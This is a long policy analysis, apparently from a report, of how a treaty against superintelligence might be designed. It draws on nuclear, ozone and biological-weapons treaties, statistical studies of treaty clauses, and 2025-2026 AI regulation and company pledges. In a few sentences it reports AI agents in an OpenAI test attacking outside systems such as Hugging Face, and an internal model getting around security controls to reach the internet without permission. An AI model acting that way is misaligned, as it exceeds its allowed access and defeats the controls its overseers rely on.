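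Similarly, critics of a compute cap expect that it would push researchers to look harder for methods that need less computing power. The naval case can't show how successful they would be, but it suggests that limiting one input redirects research without necessarily reducing it.

Treaties that have nothing to do with weapons can also lead people to switch to something the treaty left out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals called CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer. Industry replaced many of them with HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate, often thousands of times as much per tonne as carbon dioxide. Governments did not agree to limit HFCs until 2016.

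### Why the ozone treaty grew

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a short treaty that became a strong one. It was built on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which members promised to do research, share information and take "appropriate measures", but set no limit on any chemical. Two months after the convention, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed at Montreal to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996.

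Several provisions of the Montreal Protocol helped. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, and later to stop selling to them, so staying out meant losing access to the main markets. Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. Members can also tighten the schedule for a chemical the protocol already covers, with a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. The change then binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country ratifies for itself, which is one reason HFCs took so long to include.

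In the preamble to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the members promise to seek an end to all nuclear tests "for all time". But any amendment needs the consent of the United States, Russia and Britain, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. In 1988 six countries proposed extending the ban to underground tests. Enough members supported them to force a conference in January 1991, where the United States made it clear that it would block the change.

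Governments wrote a separate Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, after the Cold War had ended and Moscow and Washington had stopped testing. But it can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified it, but it is still not in force because nine of the 44 are missing. The United States and China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) recounts that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, provided that those countries accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

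The biological convention failed to add provisions for a different reason. Its members spent years drafting a verification protocol, but the United States withdrew its support in 2001. According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, one American objection was that the protocol would give the false impression that inspectors could detect a biological weapons programme. American officials had raised a similar objection to an unverified test ban in the 1950s, fearing that empty pledges would create illusions of progress. They may have been right both times, but the convention still has no inspectorate half a century after it took effect.

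This suggests that in a superintelligence treaty, the rule for changing the limits may matter as much as the initial limits. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, either the United States or China could stop the others from permanently lowering the cap on training. A two-thirds vote would be faster, but neither country is likely to let other governments set the limits on its AI industry. A schedule that lowers the cap automatically unless the council agrees to stop it might be easier to accept, since each country would have approved the schedule in advance.

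The ozone treaty also had advantages that no provision could have created. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest came to see a market in substitutes. Scher estimates the CFC market at the time at about $10 billion, compared with a stock-market value of $4 trillion for Nvidia alone in 2025. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets a year's sales against a company's value, but AI is certainly a far larger industry.

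Verification was easier too. The protocol has no inspectorate and relies on figures that governments report, but independent scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere, and the nearest equivalent is AI Frontiers' proposal to compare chip production records with declared chips.

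### Agreeing on the goal before the details

Some supporters of an AI treaty conclude from this history that governments should start talking before anyone has settled the provisions. One of them, who closely followed the negotiations for a pandemic treaty, argues that countries with a clear, shared goal can work out strong rules as they go. The nuclear powers dealt with testing, the spread of weapons, missiles and the protection of nuclear material in separate agreements over several decades, never in one complete treaty. On this view, detailed drafts like MIRI's will not determine what governments eventually sign, and waiting until the details are clear only wastes time.

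The pandemic treaty is this writer's example of what happens without a shared goal. In 2021 members of the World Health Organization agreed that they urgently needed a binding agreement, but some mainly wanted fairer access to vaccines, and others wanted money for health systems, more reliable supply chains or closer attention to animal diseases. The text they produced contains a little of everything, leaves each government in control of its own health policy and, in the writer's judgement, commits nobody to very much. The writer argues that an AI treaty could avoid this because it has a simple aim, which is that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe.

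The ozone treaty supports this view. The members of the Vienna Convention had agreed on almost no details, but they knew what they wanted to protect, and within two years they had agreed on a binding limit. Their goal was also easy to turn into limits on the tonnes of a few chemicals, which would be hard to do for "preventing pandemics".

The weapons treaties are less encouraging. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed to eliminate nuclear weapons, but they failed because they disagreed about controls. By 1958 both said they wanted to end nuclear tests, but they spent the next five years arguing over inspections. All three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention endorsed its goal while one of them, the Soviet Union, was secretly expanding its weapons programme. Governments that share a goal may still distrust each other too much to act on it, and they have to address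 that distrust in a treaty's detailed provisions.

Governments don't yet agree that nobody should build superintelligence. Campaigners for an AI treaty may agree on this, but several companies are trying to build it, and their governments haven't told them to stop. If negotiators began with "safe AI" as the common aim, they could easily produce something like the pandemic treaty, with separate articles on jobs, copyright, military AI and access for poorer countries. A narrow goal, such as "no one may train a model more capable than those that exist today", would make this less likely. It would leave nearly all the details open, but negotiators would at least know what the details were meant to achieve.

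### When a first treaty becomes a substitute

A weak first treaty can also reduce the demand for a stronger one. Kimball and Boese say this happened after 1963. Fallout had frightened the public more than anything else about nuclear testing. Once the tests moved underground, people lost interest, and governments felt less pressure to ban those too.

Kennedy made the problem worse by promising his military chiefs an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories in return for their support for the treaty. This strengthened the institutions with the most reason to defend the tests that the treaty still allowed. An AI treaty could go wrong in the same way if governments won AI companies' support for a narrow ban, say on helping people make biological weapons, by promising to leave general AI development alone.

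The partial ban may not have delayed a complete one. Khrushchev had refused every inspection, and the American military would have opposed a full ban, so the realistic alternative in 1963 was probably no treaty. Kimball and Boese credit the treaty with setting a precedent for later agreements, and the NPT followed five years later. The treaty seems to have made other agreements easier to reach and a complete test ban less urgent.

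The risk that a first treaty will take the place of a stronger one is probably greatest when the first treaty removes the harm people can see but leaves the main danger alone. A ban on AI-assisted cyberattacks would do this, but a chip register would not, because it would solve no problem that voters worry about and would give governments a tool they need for stronger limits. Negotiators who can get only a small agreement should therefore prefer one that builds the means to enforce a larger one.

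### How much time the AI case allows

Most of the gaps in these treaties took a long time to close.

| What the treaty left out | Gap opened | Gap closed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on ozone-destroying chemicals | 1985 | 1987 | 2 years |
| Limits on the number of cruisers | 1922 | 1930 | 8 years |
| Effective search for undeclared nuclear work | 1970 | 1997, for countries that accept it | 27 years |
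| Limits on HFCs | 1987 | 2016 | 29 years |
| A ban on underground nuclear tests | 1963 | Agreed in 1996, not in force | 63 years so far |
| Inspections for biological weapons | 1972 | Never | 54 years so far |

The world could tolerate these delays because weapons programmes were slow and expensive, and because it could recover from each failure. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for about two decades without causing a pandemic. North Korea left the NPT and tested a bomb in 2006, and the treaty remained in force. Even after the naval limits collapsed and a terrible war followed, there were still people who could write better treaties.

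Countries would have much less time to add a missing provision to an AI treaty. If training methods become three to ten times more efficient each year, a cap on training set at 1% of the computing power needed for a dangerous model would work for about two to four years. Among these cases, only the ozone treaty's parties closed their gap that quickly. The Additional Protocol came six years after inspectors learned about Iraq's nuclear programme, and a training cap would have failed by then.

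The harm from a successful violation could also be permanent. If a secret project built a superintelligence that its makers couldn't control, there might be no government left to negotiate a fix like the Additional Protocol. Scher points out that uncontrollable AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, would also destroy the state that built it, but this deters only governments that believe it.

However, a breach of an AI treaty need not be catastrophic if the cap is far below the dangerous level. A violator caught training a model ten times over the limit would expose a weakness in the treaty without causing a catastrophe, much as Iraq did, and governments could then fix the weakness if they acted within a year or two. A high cap saves members money at first, but the first violation might cause a catastrophe before governments could fix the treaty. The less confident negotiators are that they have found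 every necessary provision, the lower they should set the cap.

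## Statistical studies of treaty design

A few well-known treaties can show how leaving out a provision caused problems, but a different choice of cases might suggest the opposite. Researchers have therefore also compared large numbers of treaties, recording which clauses they contain, how many countries join and whether outcomes improve. Most of these studies code each clause only as present or absent.

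### What governments usually include

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) examines a random sample of 234 UN-registered agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Just over half provide for monitoring, though in some cases members only report on themselves. About half deal with how to settle disputes. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements contain formal punishments, but far fewer of the environmental and security agreements do. The typical agreement has an end date and a withdrawal clause, and does not create a new organisation.

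Treaties without inspectors or sanctions are therefore fairly common, though less so in arms control. International organisations help with monitoring in 63% of the disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. The 63% is a rough figure because the sample is too small to include many disarmament agreements.

Koremenos argues that governments choose clauses to suit the problem. If each member would gain by cheating while the others complied, it makes sense to let a third party settle disputes and set punishments. Members that only need to agree on a technical standard don't need punishments, because nobody gains by departing from it. In Gan's model of an AI pause, both countries are tempted to cheat, so by this reasoning their treaty would need punishments. If *The Manhattan Trap* is right that a well-informed state wouldn't want to break out, the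 treaty would need much less enforcement.

Governments can also enforce a treaty in ways its text does not mention. Koremenos (2011) points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no punishment provisions, while the coffee agreements of the 1960s describe theirs in great detail, and argues that governments may leave out important clauses by design. The United States did enforce the nuclear treaty to some extent in the 1970s, when it pressured South Korea and Taiwan into giving up plans for plants to reprocess nuclear fuel (Chayes and Chayes, *On Compliance*, 1993). A study based only on the text would class the treaty as unenforced.

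### Which clauses go with results

The largest attempt to find out whether treaties work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the team, summarise it in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team collected 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties with more than two parties. About 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*.

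Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what they were meant to. The team found no measurable overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security, though in some of these areas the reason may be a lack of good studies. A few treaties seem to have had the opposite of their intended effect. For example, child labour rose after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may get diplomatic credit for signing such treaties and face few consequences for ignoring them.

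For treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules, and enforcement such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement among the planned comparisons, so the team hadn't simply searched the data for a feature that worked.

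A study that tests clauses one at a time can easily miss clauses that work only in combination. Such a study might lead a negotiator to keep an AI treaty's sanctions and drop its inspectors, even though governments can't punish a violation that nobody has detected. In the earlier fault tree, the cap on training and the monitoring of chips each achieved nothing without the other.

The method also limits what the result can show about the size of any effect. To combine outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, the team converted each into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error:

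Z = b / SE.

Z measures how clearly the data distinguish an effect from zero. Four times as much data would roughly halve the standard error and double Z, even though the treaty had done no more good. The finding therefore links enforcement to detectable effects, but it doesn't show how much enforcement would reduce the risk from a secret AI project. The sample also excludes treaties between only two countries, including the main American–Soviet agreements on nuclear missiles, which are among the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China.

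### Whether demanding treaties lose members

Many scholars believe that governments have to choose between depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and participation, meaning how many states join. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They estimated how the number of countries that had ratified each one by 2006 varied with its features, adjusting for how long it had been open. The ranges below are based on their standard errors.

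| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |

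Precise targets seem to deter countries from joining environmental treaties, but monitoring and enforcement don't seem to. If the same held for AI, dropping inspections would attract few extra members. But the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that monitoring and enforcement could still reduce membership by a fifth. Bernauer and colleagues also concede that these provisions may be largely nominal in environmental treaties. A yearly report on fish catches is much less intrusive than foreign officials in a data centre.

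The results for assistance are more useful to negotiators. In this model the effects multiply, so a treaty with both specific targets and assistance for all members would attract about 25% more countries than one with neither. An AI treaty could offer to pay for inspections or give members access to approved AI services. The very large figure for developing countries probably exaggerates the effect of assistance, because governments tend to offer it in treaties that already need nearly every country to join.

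In a further check, Bernauer and colleagues found no sign that treaties requiring unanimous decisions attracted more members. This is weak evidence against the idea that a treaty needs a consensus rule to attract many members, though the United States and China may care far more about a veto over AI than most countries care about a veto over wildlife.

Gilligan (2004) argues on theoretical grounds that the trade-off should arise only when every member has to adopt the same policy. If a treaty can ask more of some countries than of others, a reluctant country can join without weakening the rules for the rest. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, reports that the few statistical comparisons of treaties with large and small memberships fit this argument.

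An AI treaty has less room for such flexibility. A country with a looser cap on training would be the obvious place to build a dangerous model, so the cap has to be much the same everywhere. Gilligan expects the trade-off in this situation. Other duties could vary more. For example, a country with no large data centres could do without resident inspectors.

A count of ratifications also treats all countries alike, but an AI treaty with 150 members would achieve little if the United States and China stayed out. Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties from smaller negotiating forums tended to have larger effects, perhaps because a text that has to satisfy everyone gets weaker. Their finding gives some support to the MIRI draft's plan to start with the two leading countries.

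### Why good compliance may mean little

Governments obey most of their treaties, and few treaties punish violations. This doesn't show that punishment is unnecessary, because governments choose which treaties to write and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

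Downs and colleagues model two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by restoring its own tariffs for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the assumptions, but it is more generally true that the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cut gets deeper.

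Cold War arms treaties mostly fit this pattern. SALT II, an American–Soviet agreement of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, so each side could comply while carrying out much of what it had planned. The far more ambitious naval treaty of 1922 had many more violations. In trade, governments made punishment much easier when they agreed to deeper commitments in the 1990s. They had authorised retaliation only once under the old rules, but under the new ones authorisation is automatic unless every member objects.

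The treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic weapons are awkward cases because they produced real cuts without formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have disarmed anyway. That is plausible, but the missile treaty dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up, and the same kind of argument could explain away almost any deep treaty that worked without enforcement.

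By this argument, early compliance with an AI treaty could be misleading. If governments capped training at a level no developer would reach for five years, compliance would be perfect for those five years. That would not show whether developers would comply once the cap stopped them from building a model they wanted.

### Managing violations or punishing them

Downs and colleagues were attacking what they called the "managerial school", best known from the earlier article by Chayes and Chayes. In this view, most violations are not deliberate. They happen because treaties are ambiguous, governments lack money and trained officials, and big changes take time. The school also holds that sanctions are costly, hard to organise and often ineffective, so members should instead clarify the rules, help those who are struggling and make everyone's conduct visible.

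Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the figures. The remedy was technical help, since punishing them would have achieved nothing.

Chayes and Chayes also describe a case in which the United States tolerated a violation with higher stakes. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the two countries' treaty on missile defences. They argued about it for years, and the United States made progress on other arms agreements conditional on resolving the dispute. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. American leaders could be patient because the radar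 didn't threaten the treaty's basic bargain.

Both camps cite the rules on oil pollution from ships as evidence for their view. Limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea had little success for more than twenty years, with discharges at three to thirty times the legal amount. From 1978 governments required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all owners complied. Managerial scholars credit the better design of this rule, since inspectors could check compliance in port. Downs and colleagues add that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. The case suggests that rules about equipment work better than rules about its use, provided someone can stop owners from earning money with equipment that breaks the rules. An AI treaty could apply this by letting inspectors switch off chips that fail a check.

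How much noncompliance an AI treaty can tolerate depends on the breach. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits, which work well enough even though many drivers go a little too fast, but they expect national security treaties to need stricter compliance. An AI treaty could take their managerial approach only if its cap were low enough that a first violation would be harmless, and it would still need sanctions or force in reserve.

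Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They prefer to study enforcement partly because governments know how to change it. That reason also applies to a superintelligence treaty, because nobody knows how to make governments value a halt more.

### Why correlations can't show that a provision is necessary

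If governments fit clauses to problems, as Koremenos argues, a useful clause can look harmful. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and that enforcement adds 20 percentage points to a treaty's chance of success:

| | Success without enforcement | Success with enforcement | Treaties with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 70% | 90% | 10 of 100 |
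| Hard problems | 20% | 40% | 80 of 100 |

Altogether, 41 of the 90 treaties with enforcement succeed (46%), compared with 67 of the 110 without it (61%). Enforcement seems to lower the success rate by 15 points because governments mostly use it where success is unlikely. Such comparisons can also make enforcement look more effective than it is, because governments that already mean to comply have little reason to object to sanctions. So the association Hoffman's team found could overstate or understate the effect of enforcement.

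The same problem affects who joins. The team found larger effects when studies measured them from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may themselves influence governments, but governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change course. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies to a study that stressed this kind of selection bias, and argues that a treaty can attract states inclined to comply and still constrain them afterwards. That is reasonable, but it means that a good compliance record reflects both selection and constraint, in unknown proportions.

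Failed negotiations leave no treaty to study. If governments tried to negotiate twenty treaties with strict inspections and twenty without, they might conclude five of the first group and fifteen of the second. If every finished treaty then got 100 members, comparing the finished treaties would show no effect of inspections on membership, even though inspections had prevented ten agreements. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the toughest problems may never produce a treaty, and that they have probably underestimated how much specific targets deter countries. They point out that membership still varies from 1 country to 180, so negotiators can't have removed everything that governments dislike, but this variation doesn't show how many negotiations failed.

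The most serious limitation for AI is that these studies measure average improvement. A pollution treaty that 95% of factories obey is a success, whereas a superintelligence treaty could fail because of one secret project. Even a perfect record would prove little. The earlier target, a 95% chance of holding for twenty years, allows a total risk of about 0.26% a year. Showing with 95% confidence that a design meets it would take

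ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0026) ≈ 1,150 years

of operation without a failure, added up over all the treaties that use it. That is about twenty treaties, each lasting as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has so far.

### What the studies offer negotiators

None of these studies compares short treaties with long ones, so they give no reason to prefer either. They are more useful for deciding what to offer to cut when a government asks for a shorter text, and they give little support for cutting enforcement. A negotiator who has to cut something could move the sanctions into a separate understanding, as the nuclear powers did in practice, although an unwritten threat is easier to doubt.

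The statistical evidence also supports including clauses on assistance and dispute settlement. A removal test would discard these, as it would the duty to do safety research in Gan's model. But they may bring in countries that would otherwise host forbidden projects. Cutting them would shorten the treaty, but might leave members with more countries to monitor and pressure from outside.

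## Rules and pledges in force: narrow and broad AI regulation in practice

Several governments have started to regulate AI developers. Like the draft treaties, their rules vary in length and scope, with some covering many uses of AI and others only the most capable models. None of the main laws in Europe or the United States caps how capable a model may be, but the rules give some idea of how quickly governments can agree, how well thresholds keep up with the technology, and what happens when a government acts without detailed rules.

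### A long European law and a short Californian one

The European Union's AI Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and puts heavy duties on companies that sell AI for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring or policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

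California's SB 53 covers only developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting compute from any later fine-tuning. It is a small fraction of the European law's length.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| From proposal to signature | 38 months | 9 months |
| Threshold for frontier models | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
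| Main duties for frontier developers | Test models, reduce risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| Frontier duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Largest fine for breaking them | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The nine months don't include California's earlier failed attempt. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut their models down. One of his objections was that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models but requires much less of their developers. This suggests that the law passed more because its requirements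 were weaker than because its scope was narrow.

Most delays to the European law have been outside its chapter on general models. Its rules on high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. In November 2025 the European Commission therefore proposed postponing most of these rules to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. The duties on frontier models already applied, and the proposal did not postpone them. Negotiators who want a broad treaty could likewise give the limits on frontier AI their own chapter and timetable.

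Both laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. The Commission could not fine developers of general models until August 2026. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million under the European law and $1 million per violation under the Californian one.

Both thresholds will weaken as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP when Newsom signed SB 53 will take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below both thresholds. California's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Commission can change the European threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, and it can also add individual models below the threshold. The longer European law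 is easier to keep up to date because its drafters included a procedure for changing it.

Under both laws, a developer may train a model of any size. The Commission can have a dangerous model taken off the European market, but it can't stop anyone from training one in Texas.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic supported laws that required so little. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping the information they produced would help lawmakers write better rules later. Amodei now thinks it is time for those rules. He wants frontier models to undergo compulsory testing, as aircraft do, and wants the government to be able to block a model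 that fails.

### Control without a published code

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the US government test their most advanced models before release. Taking part was voluntary, and Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about whether companies would get enough in return. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained most of what a workable system would need, except a requirement to comply. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, worried instead that the order gave officials wide discretion and avoided the usual rule-making procedures and the courts.

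Heath's worry soon looked better founded. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats the result as de facto licensing.

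The episode shows that a strong government can take a model off the market within days, using an existing power and without detailed rules. This helps the case for a short treaty, since some of the enforcement could rest on existing national law. But the Commerce Department withdrew finished products and did not stop any training. The withdrawal also depended on Anthropic's sole control of the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose this control once they publish a model. An order to the developer could not then recall the copies.

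This approach made regulation less predictable. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June some people in the industry were longing for the kind of regulation they had under President Biden. In October the government still hadn't published its testing framework. Conner lists basic questions this left open: which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a participating company may share its models with other governments.

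A company can live with this uncertainty because it can ask the White House for clarification. A rival government would find it much harder. China could not check whether the United States was following a rule it hadn't seen, and it would know that US officials could restore a model a month after withdrawing it. In Gan's model of a pause, arguments about how to respond to a violation shorten the time that cooperation can last. A treaty therefore needs some details that a powerful government could leave out of its domestic rules, especially about what counts as a violation.

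### What the companies offered in September

Some developers had begun to slow down before anyone agreed on a plan. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Over the summer, without being told to, AI agents in an OpenAI test had also attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

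On 12 September Amodei cited this incident in an essay calling for slower progress. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
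3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The second depends on the other companies and partly on the US government, since some kinds of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems. The third depends on China. Amodei wrote that without the third step, American companies could slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese ones, or the Chinese projects would pull ahead.

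Three rivals supported him within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts, but they committed themselves to different amounts:

- Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" and proposed nothing. Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from him.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to let in outside evaluators. He would welcome federal standards but said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules, according to ABC News.
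- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed work. In July he had proposed a standards body to test frontier models from every company.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, answered that OpenAI and Anthropic were already free to slow down. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies asking for them. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was turning into a panic. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability, not an approval system, to keep developers careful. The European Union will try a version of this from 9 December 2026, when its new strict liability rules start.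 Under these rules, an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless.

Sacks was right that each company could have acted alone, and Altman had said much the same. But a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to those that don't, and a common rule prevents much of that loss. Liability is also a poor remedy for the danger the treaty drafters have in mind, because it makes a company pay only after the harm is done, and if an AI system took power permanently, there would be no court left to hear the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that developers should face both liability and regulation.

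Other critics doubted whether Amodei should have any part in setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the attack on racing but asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was currently winning the race. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic and end open models. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to let someone else choose the limits, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

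### What had followed by December

The first joint result came on 29 September, 17 days after the essay, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page text, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", Amodei called it a start, and Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

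On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". In official American usage, a treaty against superintelligence would now seem to cover every chatbot. Drafters who defined their bans by a number of operations rather than by the word avoided this problem.

| Step | Who has to agree | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Each company alone | Anthropic has started working with them; OpenAI has promised to |
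| Waiting period before a new model helps to build the next | Each company alone | Anthropic is trying 14 days |
| Common standards and limits on pace | Rival companies, with government support | A voluntary accord with no limit on pace |
| Agreement with China | Both governments | A hotline for reporting incidents |

Both leading companies also postponed training. OpenAI did so in September, after one of its internal models got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said no incident had forced the decision. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed setting limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence and revising them over time.

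In his November essay, Amodei also asks Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the training or release of models. The law would set a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, before developers could use a much more capable new model to help develop its successors. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

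In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a co-author of Plan A, estimates how much time these steps would gain. Postponing the pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the longer wait gains that much only if it applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

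Two months is about a third of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues guess the United States has over China, so the United States could impose a waiting period of this length on its own. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any American lead, so he regards an agreement with China as probably unavoidable. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. National rules and a small international agreement might be enough if Amodei is right, but would fall far short if Lifland is.

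These steps also have to offset the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this acceleration with Amodei's calls to slow down. METR's assessment covers October, so it is too early to show whether the promises made in September had any effect.

### Declarations without limits

At the United Nations in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better incident reporting. But Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

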